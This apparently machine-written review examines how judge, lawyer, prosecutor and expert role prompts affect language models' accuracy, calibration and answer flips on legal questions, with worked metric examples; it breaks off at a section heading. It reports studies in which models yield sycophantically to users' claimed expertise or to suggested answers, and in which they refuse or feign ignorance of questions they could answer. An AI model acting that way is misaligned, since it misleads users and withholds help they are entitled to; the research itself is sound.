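# Language models as legal judges: how judge, lawyer and prosecutor prompts affect accuracy and calibration

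## Role prompts, legal questions and the measures of reliability

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. People now ask these models legal questions in legal practice, teaching and some courts and public agencies, and they often begin with a line such as "You are a judge" or "You are a prosecutor". That line is a role prompt, an instruction that assigns the model a character, or persona, before it gets the task. The persona can be a profession, a level of expertise or a demographic identity.

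A role prompt could change how often the model is right, how much confidence it reports, or which side benefits when it errs. Researchers look for these effects by comparing the role with a no-role baseline, in which the same model answers the same question without a persona. They also compare model families from different developers, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, because a prompt can help one family and hurt another.

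Developers have recommended role prompts, but their stated reasons have changed. In guidance that was online in November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that roles offer "enhanced accuracy" and named legal analysis as an example. The guidance compared two sample answers about a software licence. The answer without a role calls the contract standard, while the answer given in the role of general counsel at a large technology company urges the reader not to sign. The second prompt also mentions that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion, so the role is only one of three differences between the prompts. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, makes the smaller claim that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone".

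### System message and user message

In a chat system, a role can be assigned in the system prompt, also called the system message, or in the user message. Whoever builds the application provides the system prompt, and the person using it types the user message. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) defines the system prompt as containing instructions that apply throughout the conversation and override conflicting instructions elsewhere.

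According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), operators generally keep the system prompt private and most platforms instruct the model to conceal it. Someone who uses a legal application may therefore get answers from a model prompted to act as an advocate without knowing it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which the company's own rules outrank the application developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. According to the document, context can change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness and objectivity. Under this design, "You are a prosecutor" should change the tone of an answer but not its statement of the law. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully meet this target.

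The placement of instructions in a prompt can affect how well a model follows them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same block of essay-writing rules in the system prompt and in the user message. Moving the rules to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, with no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the test used writing rules rather than personas, the results give little evidence about the size of any effect on legal answers. They are still a good reason for studies of role prompts to report where in the prompt the role was placed.

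### The model's role, the user's role and the identity of the parties

A prompt might read, "You are a judge. I represent the defendant, a woman of nineteen. Should the court grant bail?" The first sentence gives the model a role, and the second states the user's role and describes a party. Discussions of "role effects" easily conflate these three elements, although each can change the answer on its own.

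Some experiments vary the role that the prompt assigns to the model. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarise Swiss judgments under judge, prosecutor, defence and no-role prompts. The judge prompt opens with "You are a judge and obliged to make an impartial decision", while the no-role baseline is just a request for a summary.

A user's claim about their own expertise does not change the model's persona. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests prompts such as "I am an expert in this area. I think the answer is X." Claims of rank increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally yielded more often on economics questions as the user's stated expertise rose. In GPT-5.4, stated expertise affected how sharply yielding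 increased with the model's own uncertainty.

The evidence is less clear on whether the user's identity matters without any such push. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, added invented user profiles to prompts for nine models. On factual questions, the profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy; the models changed their answers in response to the user's challenge. By contrast, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 differed with the writer's ethnicity and gender. They placed real conversations from people of known background before yes-or-no questions about the user's legal rights. They chose the legal questions on which each model was least certain, which probably explains some of the difference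 between the two studies.

The user's side in a dispute can also influence the answer. In the simulated consultations of *DLawBench* (2026), models acting as lawyers tended to start from the client's account of the dispute and then find law to support it. A model prompted with "You are a lawyer" may therefore favour the client because of the persona, the person asking, or both.

A prompt can also quote a third person. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) gave neither the model nor the user a role, but added one line to law exam questions, crediting an answer to someone of a given rank. Gemma 3 12B answered 46% correctly without this line. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points when the line credited a wrong answer to an undergraduate law student, and by about 40 points when it credited one to "senior legal counsel".

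The parties' identities are facts of the case. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, and recorded how often the output of 16 models changed. Some of the details concern court personnel, such as the judge's age, but these are also facts in the case file, and the model's persona stays constant.

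### What the three offices require

A judge hears both parties and decides between them impartially. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point to a tension in this duty, since a judge should be open to good arguments but should not side with whichever advocate is more convincing.

A defence lawyer owes loyalty to the accused and works to present what favours the client and answer the prosecution's case, so a one-sided answer from a model prompted to act as one may be what the user asked for. It becomes an error when the user takes it for a neutral prediction of what a court will decide.

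The prosecutor's role is harder to classify because prosecutors bring the accusation, but in some legal systems they must do more than argue against the defence. Cho and colleagues explain that Article 6 of the Swiss Criminal Procedure Code obliges prosecutors to consider evidence of innocence as well as evidence of guilt, and their prosecutor prompt states this duty. If the prompt says only "You are a prosecutor", the model has to rely on whatever its training data associate with the word. Results from one wording may therefore not hold for the other.

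### Judging a case and grading an answer

The word "judge" has two meanings in research on language models. In this reference, a model judge is a language model asked to decide a legal question or case, and a model grader is one that scores other models' answers. The literature usually calls the second practice "LLM-as-a-judge", but Hu and colleagues apply that phrase to models that decide criminal cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) covers both activities, since it tested models as candidates in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and as markers of that exam.

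Evidence about models that grade answers does not transfer directly to models that act as legal judges. *SLMJury* (2026) gave personas to small models that marked answers right or wrong, and a "strict" persona cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% by leading it to reject correct answers. This is a reason for caution about personas in weak models, but the task had a definite solution and no opposing parties. Suttle and Lillis similarly distinguish a judge, who must settle the legal question, from the judge of a debating contest, who decides which side argued better.

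### What counts as a right answer

The simplest answer key is a public record. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models direct questions about US federal cases, starting with whether a given case exists. Error rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2, though developers have long since replaced these models. The design is still attractive because marking the answers requires no interpretation.

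Exam answer keys are an imperfect measure of a model's legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 305 closed questions to 15 models. All 15 missed a criminal law question on when the legal protection of life begins, a point on which doctrine is divided. Only one correctly answered a question on a 2024 constitutional ruling that probably came too late for the training data, and a role prompt cannot supply a ruling the model has never encountered. One answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". A wrong mark can therefore reflect ignorance, a scholarly dispute or a misprint.

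A third kind of answer key is the court's actual decision. In legal judgment prediction, a model predicts that decision from a description of the facts. The description usually comes from the judgment itself, and Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that such texts are written from the prosecution's perspective. The decision is also an uncertain key, because a higher court might have decided differently.

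In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) examine the effect of that uncertainty at the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases and a Grand Chamber of 17 has the final word in a few. They trained a classifier in the conventional way, treating Chamber rulings as correct. Its predictions had a weak positive correlation with later Chamber rulings (14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect) and almost no correlation with Grand Chamber rulings (minus 5). The second figure is imprecise because the test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases. Still, a model can learn to predict a court's rulings without learning to predict those of the body above it.

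Where neither a record nor a ruling is available, researchers ask experts, who do not always agree. Three attorneys marked 341 items to check the model grader in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), and on average they agreed with the majority 83.4% of the time. The lowest possible figure on yes-or-no items is 67%, because at least two of three people always match the majority. If all three marked every item, they were unanimous on only about half. Some disagreements are slight. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) counts a model as wrong if it labels a precedent "criticized" where the expert label is "disagreed with", though a lawyer might not consider that an error.

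Some legal questions may have no right answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote of the "open texture" of rules, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) concludes from this that some legal arguments can be neither proved nor disproved, even though much legal practice is determinate once the facts are settled. Ronald Dworkin replied to Hart that even hard cases have a right answer, which proper interpretation can discover. Their disagreement matters little for testing, because a right answer that competent lawyers cannot agree on cannot serve as an answer key. Suttle and Lillis therefore define a hard question as one on which competent experts are likely to disagree, and they use appeal decisions with at least one dissent as a proxy for such questions.

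An accuracy score means little on questions that divide legal experts. Researchers can still ask whether a role prompt changes the answer, which party benefits, and whether the model's confidence reflects the division among experts. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) addresses the last question by comparing models' confidence with the votes of the Strasbourg judges. By that standard, a model that is 95% confident in the outcome of a four-to-three decision is overconfident, even if it picks the winning side. Such mismatches seem to be common. On French court decisions, *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.30 where legal experts had disagreed and 0.15 where they had agreed.

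### Accuracy, calibration and the direction of errors

Stated confidence is the probability, given by a model in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The table lists the common measures in this field.

| Measure | Formula | Better when |
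|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all answers | higher |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | for each group of answers with similar confidence: (group size ÷ all answers) × absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy; then add up the groups | lower |
| Brier score | average of (stated probability − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 | lower |
| False guilty rate | FP ÷ (TN + FP) | lower |
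| False not-guilty rate | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | lower |

The last two formulas follow Jeong and Lee, who count a guilty verdict as the "positive" result. FP is the number of innocent defendants the model convicts, and TN is the number it acquits. TP is the number of guilty defendants it convicts, and FN is the number it acquits. The false guilty rate is the share of innocent defendants the model convicts, and the false not-guilty rate is the share of guilty defendants it acquits. A model can have high accuracy even if one of these rates is high. If 90 defendants are guilty and 10 are innocent, a model that convicts everybody is 90% accurate but has a false guilty rate of 100%. "Innocent" here normally means that the court acquitted the defendant, so the doubts about using court decisions as the answer key also apply.

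In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence in three ways. They asked the models to state it, inferred it from agreement among repeated answers, or used the probability of the answer's first token (unit of text). They computed ECE over ten confidence groups. On science questions, an "expert" persona raised the confidence of three models from 2024 and a "layman" persona lowered it, while accuracy stayed about the same.

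An invented example shows how such a change affects the measures. Under one role, a model answers 60 of 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It answers the other 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 right. Under a second role, it gives the same answers, but at 95% confidence for the first group and 85% for the second.

| | Confidence on 60 answers (45 right) | Confidence on 40 answers (28 right) | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
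|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First role | 90% | 70% | 73% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Second role | 95% | 85% | 73% | 0.18 | 0.23 |

In the first group, accuracy is 45/60, or 75%, and the model's confidence under the first role is 15 points higher. In the second group, confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Under the second role, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 15 points, and the ECE doubles to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18.

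For the Brier score, each right answer given at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum for the first role is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 28 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49 = 21, an average of 0.21 over 100 questions. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the second role. The answers are the same under both roles, but a lawyer who checks only those below 80% confidence would review 40 under the first role and none under the second.

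A model can have low calibration error and still not be useful. If the model reported 73% confidence for every question, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score about 0.20, better than under either role, but the lawyer couldn't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Answer flips

An answer flip occurs when changing the prompt changes the model's answer to a question. Many answers can flip while accuracy barely changes, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 500 legal questions, first without a role and then with one. The role turns 40 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right. At least 65 answers have flipped, but accuracy falls by only 15 questions, or three percentage points.

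Because both runs use the same questions, their results should be compared question by question. McNemar's test excludes the questions that both runs get right or both get wrong, and checks whether the remaining changes lean in one direction. Its statistic is the squared difference between the number of changes in each direction, divided by the total number of changes, which here is (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225/65 = 3.46. The p-value is about 0.06, so a role with no net effect on correctness would produce an imbalance at least this large about 6% of the time. The difference in accuracy is not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

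Yet 65 of 500 answers (13%) changed. On multiple-choice questions the true share may be higher, because this count leaves out switches from one wrong option to another, which don't affect accuracy. McNemar's test does not measure how many answers changed. If the role had turned 15 right answers wrong and changed nothing else, accuracy would have fallen by the same three points, but the statistic would have been 15 and the result highly significant, with only 3% of answers changed.

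This turnover in answers matters in law because each answer may concern a different person. Correcting one person's case does not help a defendant whose correct acquittal becomes a conviction. Flips also conflict with the principle that courts should treat like cases alike, because two people with the same facts could get different outcomes if two offices began their prompts with different sentences. If those sentences are in hidden system prompts, neither person can contest them.

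Some flips are unrelated to the role, because models can give different answers to identical inputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, as Hu and colleagues note. A careful experiment therefore runs the no-role baseline at least twice. If two baseline runs differ on 12% of the questions, a 13% flip rate under a prosecutor prompt is little evidence that the role had an effect. If they differ on only 2%, the role is the likely explanation for most of the flips.

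## Expert personas on knowledge tests, by model family

The simplest test of a role prompt compares an expert persona with no role on questions with known answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles this way in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. The 2024 version covers four model families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Two of the 26 subjects were legal (professional law and international law).

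No role significantly improved accuracy over the no-role baseline, and some lowered it. Roles from the question's field were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than roles from other fields. The law category contained just two roles, lawyer and bailiff, and the full list had no judge or prosecutor.

Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question with hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but methods that picked a role in advance did little better than picking one at random. Random changes in a model's answers would produce the same pattern, because a model whose answer to a question varies will probably get it right at least once in 162 attempts.

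### Advantage, robustness and fidelity

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) first sets out how personas should affect performance. An expert persona should at least not lower it, an irrelevant detail such as a name should not change it, and a relevant detail such as more education should move it in the expected direction.

The study tested nine open models released in 2024: Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B), Llama 3 (3B, 8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 72B). Model sizes are given in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 27 tasks covered facts, reasoning and mathematics, and included 1,101 law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

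For the law task, the fixed persona was "You are an expert in law". Gemma 2 27B also wrote three personas for each question, from broad to niche. In one of the examples it was given as a guide, about a state that lets only resident US citizens own farmland, the three personas are experts in law, constitutional law, and constitutional challenges to state statutes.

The table gives the formula for each criterion, with an invented example. Suppose a model answers 50% of law questions correctly without a persona, 51% as an expert in law, 54% as an expert in constitutional law and 53% as the niche expert. With the worst of several irrelevant names, it answers 46% correctly.

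| Criterion | Formula | Desired value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage | accuracy with expert persona − accuracy without persona | zero or more | 51 − 50 = +1 |
| Robustness | lowest value, over all irrelevant personas, of (accuracy with persona − accuracy without) | zero | 46 − 50 = −4 |
| Fidelity | (pairs in expected order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs | above zero; 1 is perfect | (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

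The fidelity formula is Kendall's rank correlation. In the example, both narrower experts beat the broad one, as expected, but the niche expert does worse than the constitutional lawyer, so one of the three pairs is reversed.

Expert personas passed the first criterion on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In most of these passes, the persona made no statistically significant difference. The highest improvement rate Luz de Araujo and colleagues highlight is 37% of tasks, for Llama 3.1 70B with moderately specialised experts. Niche experts made Gemma 2 27B worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

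A persona can also pass despite a small loss in accuracy. Suppose it changes whether the answer is right on 10% of the 1,101 law questions, or about 110. The net change would then have to be about 21 questions, or 1.9 percentage points, to be significant on McNemar's test, so a one-point loss would pass as harmless.

Across all tasks, fixed personas such as "an expert in law" had no significant average effect, while more specialised ones produced small gains of about 0.8 points for each step from broad to niche. The effects tended to vary by subject. Expert personas helped or did no harm in history for every model, and hurt or failed to help in physics and engineering. The paper's examples of this pattern do not include law.

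The models did much worse on robustness. Telling a model that its name was Gustavo or Fatima, or that its favourite colour was green, could lower its score by almost 30 points. Such details significantly changed performance on 14% of tasks for the least affected model and 59% for the most affected. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and the worst of several random changes will usually be negative. Still, a drop of almost 30 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

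On a few tasks, every irrelevant persona beat the no-role baseline, so an extra opening sentence can evidently help regardless of its content. A careful test of "You are a judge" should therefore compare it with both a placebo, such as "Your name is Victor", and a prompt with no persona.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to make models more robust to irrelevant persona attributes, either by instructing them to ignore those attributes or by having them answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. These methods improved robustness in the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but generally made the smaller ones worse.

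### Why a persona can lower accuracy

A language model first learns facts and patterns in pretraining, and later training teaches it to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) suggest that a persona strengthens the habits from later training and interferes with recall of what the model learned in pretraining.

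Some of the results fit this account well. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that a model refused from 53% to 71%. Expert personas also improved scores for extracting information and for structured answers on scientific topics, but lowered them for coding. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but when given a mathematician persona, it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

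Longer expert descriptions strengthened both effects. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. The next table shows accuracy by model, with the year of first release. "Matched expert" means the persona closest to the subject, and the third column averages all twelve personas, most of them unrelated to the question. MMLU puts its law questions in the humanities group, so the last column is the closest to a result for law.

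| Model | No persona | Average persona | Matched expert | Humanities: no persona → matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 54.6% → 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 63.6% → 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 65.1% → 50.6% |
| R1-Llama 8B (2025) | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 47.7% → 45.3% |
| R1-Qwen 7B (2025) | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 44.1% → 30.9% |

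The two R1 models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on step-by-step reasoning. The expert personas, none of which was a lawyer, lowered every model's accuracy overall, but Mistral and Qwen2.5 barely changed in the humanities.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason conclude that personas both help and harm a model more when its developer has trained it more heavily to obey its system prompt. The three ordinary chat models fit this pattern. Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4 points, Qwen2.5 lost 2.7, and Llama, the most steerable, lost 22.1. But three models are little evidence for a general rule, and the Llama figure looks odd. Its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Forgetting some facts would not make a model do worse than guessing, so part of the loss may come from answers that the scoring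 program could not read.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found evidence against so large a loss of knowledge. They tested the same Llama 3.1 8B with one-line personas, and expert personas did not significantly lower performance on at least 78% of tasks. The wording and length of the persona probably explain some of the gap. The choice of baseline also matters, since removing Llama's default system prompt without adding a persona lowered its score by 4.4 points.

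The claimed benefit for style also varies by model. On a ten-point test of conversation and writing, matched expert personas raised Llama's score from 7.23 to 7.46 and left Qwen2.5's almost unchanged, but cut Mistral's from 8.74 to 7.16.

### Combining answers with and without a persona

If a persona helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to use it only where it helps. *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) introduces such a system, called Jekyll & Hyde. A language model first suggests a persona suited to the question. The system then produces one answer with that persona and one without, and a model grader picks the better one.

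Across twelve reasoning datasets, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy by an average of 9.98% over a single prompt. Personas written for each question worked better and more consistently than one persona for a whole dataset. Some of the gain may not come from the roles, since a grader that chooses between two answers can catch errors even when both come from the same prompt. A fair comparison would have the same grader choose between two answers written without roles.

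Hu, Rostami and Thomason trained a model to choose when to use an expert persona. In their system, PRISM, the model answers questions with and without expert personas and judges which answer is better. PRISM then trains a small add-on to imitate the persona answers that were judged better, and a switch that controls when the add-on is used. On Qwen2.5 7B, the switch turned on the add-on for 73% to 78% of safety prompts but only about 6% of MMLU questions, so the model answered most knowledge questions without a persona. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, compared with 69.0% with matched expert prompts.

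### Open questions, including legal ones

Most people who consult a model about the law ask open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,140 open questions in six fields, including law. It compared a neutral prompt with a general expert prompt and with two methods that chose the most suitable of 38 expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities and was not told which prompt had produced them.

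The overall averages ranged only from 4.35 to 4.39 because gains on some measures offset losses on others. The better of the two selection methods raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. It also lowered accuracy slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01, while the general expert prompt left accuracy unchanged.

On legal questions, GPT-4o mini scored highest with the neutral prompt, at 4.254. This was the neutral prompt's lowest score across the six fields, so the roles did not help where the model had the most room to improve. In medicine and psychology, the selected roles scored better than the neutral prompt.

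Xiao and colleagues think the type of question matters more than the field. Roles did slightly better when the user wanted advice and worse when the user wanted a concept explained, and the legal questions tended to ask for explanations. If so, a lawyer persona might suit "Should I sign this lease?" better than "What is consideration in contract law?" The evidence comes from one answering model and one grader, and the accuracy score is the grader's opinion, not checked against an answer key.

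In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used much newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and four sizes of Qwen3.5) along with the older Llama 3.3 70B. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, and removed the role to create a matched baseline. They also added requirements that a program could check, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences".

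With the persona, every model broke these requirements more often. The share of answers that met all of them fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4, 29 for Gemini 3 Flash and 30 for Llama 3.3. Longer answers did not explain the decline. A lawyer who needs a draft that stays within a court's word limit or uses prescribed wording may therefore do better without the persona.

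Whether answers written with a persona scored as more accurate depended on the grader. The main grader, the largest Qwen3.5 model, gave GPT-5.4 a correctness score 4.5 points higher with a persona than without one, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score 4.6 points lower. But when Gemini, GPT and Claude models regraded 200 pairs of answers, their scores conflicted on whether personas helped or hurt. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the correctness result as specific to their grader, so it cannot show that personas work better for GPT than for Claude.

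In a sample of 321 persona answers from the largest Qwen3.5 model, all containing unsupported details, about a third of those details were statistics, a quarter were named people or institutions, and some were studies or citations. The persona increased such details only slightly, mainly by making answers longer. In legal work, where a reader may rely on a citation, a longer and more expert-sounding answer contains more to check.

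### Personas for model graders

The same roles affect some model graders much more than others. Across the six personas in *SLMJury*, the gap between best and worst accuracy was 0.08 points for Qwen3 14B and 11.74 points for Phi-4-mini, the small Microsoft model that rejected correct answers in the "strict" grader role.

These two figures come from different conditions. Qwen3 14B had to give its verdict immediately, in at most ten tokens, while Phi-4-mini could reason at length first. With immediate verdicts, the gap was 0.08 points for Qwen3 14B and 1.06 for Phi-4-mini. With long reasoning, the gaps were 0.49 and 11.74 points. Phi-4-mini was more sensitive in both conditions, especially when it could reason in character before answering.

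Long reasoning made at least one model more stable. Llama 3.1 8B varied by 10.5 points when it answered at once and by 6.2 when it reasoned first. The "lenient" persona, which told the model to forgive errors, caused most of the 10.5-point gap by leading it to accept wrong answers.

### When the asker has the persona

A lawyer might write only "I am a prosecutor", without giving the model a role. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prompt on six models by placing a description of the asker before factual questions, none of them about law. The system prompt told the models to be objective and accurate, so the description should have made no difference.

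Askers with an interest in the topic did little harm to accuracy and sometimes raised it, but unrelated askers often lowered it. On yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 40% to 18%, and the later Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 53% to 44%. On general trivia, Sonnet 3 fell from 88% to 60%, while Sonnet 3.5 stayed at about 92%. Sonnet 3.5's smaller drops suggest that results for old models exaggerate the present risk, although it still lost accuracy on the medical questions.

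Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which giving the asker a persona unrelated to the question changed whether the model answered correctly. In 868 of them the model said that it lacked knowledge it had shown without the persona, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. In 35 cases the model took on the asker's identity, so "I am a prosecutor" can occasionally make a model adopt that role, as "You are a prosecutor" is meant to do. For example, when an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, one model replied that, as an orthodontist, it could not answer a geography question.

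The asker's attitude could matter more than their authority. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 32% of short factual questions correctly without a persona, and between 28% and 30% when the asker had low, medium or high authority. Accuracy fell to 16% for sceptical askers, such as a historian who demands primary sources, and to 15% for credulous ones. Lawyers often ask for sources too, so the effect is worth testing on legal questions.

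### Family, size and training

The models in the MMLU table above all have seven or eight billion parameters, so size cannot explain why Llama 3.1 lost so much more than Qwen2.5 or Mistral. The next table isolates the effect of size by comparing smaller and larger models from the same family. The years show when the models were released.

| Family | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
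| Llama 3 (2024) | MMLU, 162 roles (Zheng and colleagues) | 8B: fewer harmful roles | 70B: more harmful roles |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | same test | 7B: no significant effect from any role | 72B: no significant effect from any role |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | medical questions, unrelated asker (Akpinar and colleagues) | Haiku: −9.0 points | Sonnet: −9.0 points |
| Phi-4 (2024–25) | grading after long reasoning, gap between best and worst persona (*SLMJury*) | mini, 3.8B: 11.7 points | 14B: 1.4 points |
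| Qwen3 (2025) | same test | 4B: 0.3 points | 14B: 0.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | meeting checkable requirements (Ji and colleagues) | 4B: −24.5 points | 397B: −28.9 points |

Only the Phi-4 graders became clearly more stable with size. In the other families, the larger model was about as stable as the smaller one or somewhat less so. Qwen3 4B was much more stable than Llama 3.1 8B, which is twice its size. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no significant effect of size on robustness across their nine models, although larger models gained more from personas written for the individual question. Choosing a bigger model may therefore not make role prompts safer.

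Differences between model families may reflect differences in training. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave 16 personas to Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models and divided each model's lowest accuracy by its highest. A score of 1 means that accuracy was the same under every persona. On competition mathematics, Qwen3 was the most stable family, and Gemma 3 was modestly more stable than Llama 3. The proposed explanation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. This training favours whatever leads to the right answer, regardless of the persona in the prompt.

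Their own controlled experiment gives this explanation only weak support. The base model had a stability score of 0.62 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and reward-based training raised it only to 0.68. Ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to 0.81 but lowered accuracy. Varying the persona during reward-based training worked best. It raised stability to 0.82 and accuracy under the worst persona from 29% to 41%, while average accuracy was 47%, slightly above the base model's 43%. Developers can apparently train a model to solve problems equally well in different roles, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the result.

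None of these experiments included GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. The tests with an answer key included no models released after 2025. Ji and colleagues tested 2026 models, but on open-ended tasks that another model graded. Most of the personas were also experts with no stake in the answer, whereas a prosecutor or defence lawyer argues for one side.

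## Judge, prosecutor and defence prompts applied to the same case

No published study appears to have tested the same models on the same legal questions under judge, lawyer, prosecutor and no-role prompts and reported accuracy and calibration for each. This is the main gap in the evidence on legal role prompts. The multiple-choice tests used expert personas with no side to argue for, and the studies that used legal roles mostly measured something other than accuracy, such as what a summary leaves out.

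*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, claims an even wider research gap, that persona simulation "has not been used in the legal domain". This claim is too strong, because Cho and colleagues assigned legal roles to models in 2025. Other work on model judges keeps the role fixed. For example, Hu and colleagues opened their prompt with "You are now a judge proficient in Chinese law", so their results cannot separate the effect of the judge role from the effect of the rest of the prompt.

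The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Suppose a prosecutor prompt changes whether the answer is right on 13% of questions and lowers accuracy by three percentage points, as in the earlier invented example of answer flips. Researchers would need about 1,130 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that drop with McNemar's test. Some collections of legal exam questions are already large enough.

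### When a judge or lawyer suggests the answer

One study reports a model's accuracy and stated confidence on legal questions when the prompt presents a judge or lawyer as the model's adviser. *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 turbo, a model from 2023, on 3,180 questions from China's national judicial examination. The model answered each question, reconsidered, and then reconsidered again after seeing a suggested answer, which was either correct or a random letter. The prompt attributed the suggestion to a judge, a lawyer or nobody.

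| Source of the suggestion | Correct suggestion: accuracy (confidence) | Random suggestion: accuracy (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named ("the answer is") | 77% (95%) | 35% (94%) |
| Judge | 64% (94%) | 35% (92%) |
| Lawyer | 52% (94%) | 39% (93%) |

Without any suggestion, accuracy after the second step was 34% and confidence was 92%. GPT-4 turbo followed the judge more than the lawyer. Its accuracy differed between correct and random suggestions by 28 points when they came from a judge, 14 points when they came from a lawyer, and 42 points when no source was named. Perhaps "a judge thinks the answer is C" looks more like an opinion that could be wrong than "the answer is C" does.

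The model's average confidence stayed between 92% and 95% across these prompts, while its accuracy ranged from 35% to 77%. Expected calibration error is always at least the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so it was at least 0.56 when a judge suggested random letters and at least 0.31 when the judge was right.

The design is flawed because the model received all three steps in a single prompt, so it could see the suggestion before giving its first answer. Accuracy at the first step was already 74% with an unattributed correct suggestion, compared with 33% without one. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the model would abandon an answer it had reached independently. They also don't show what happens when the model itself plays the judge.

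### What happens to people who argue one side

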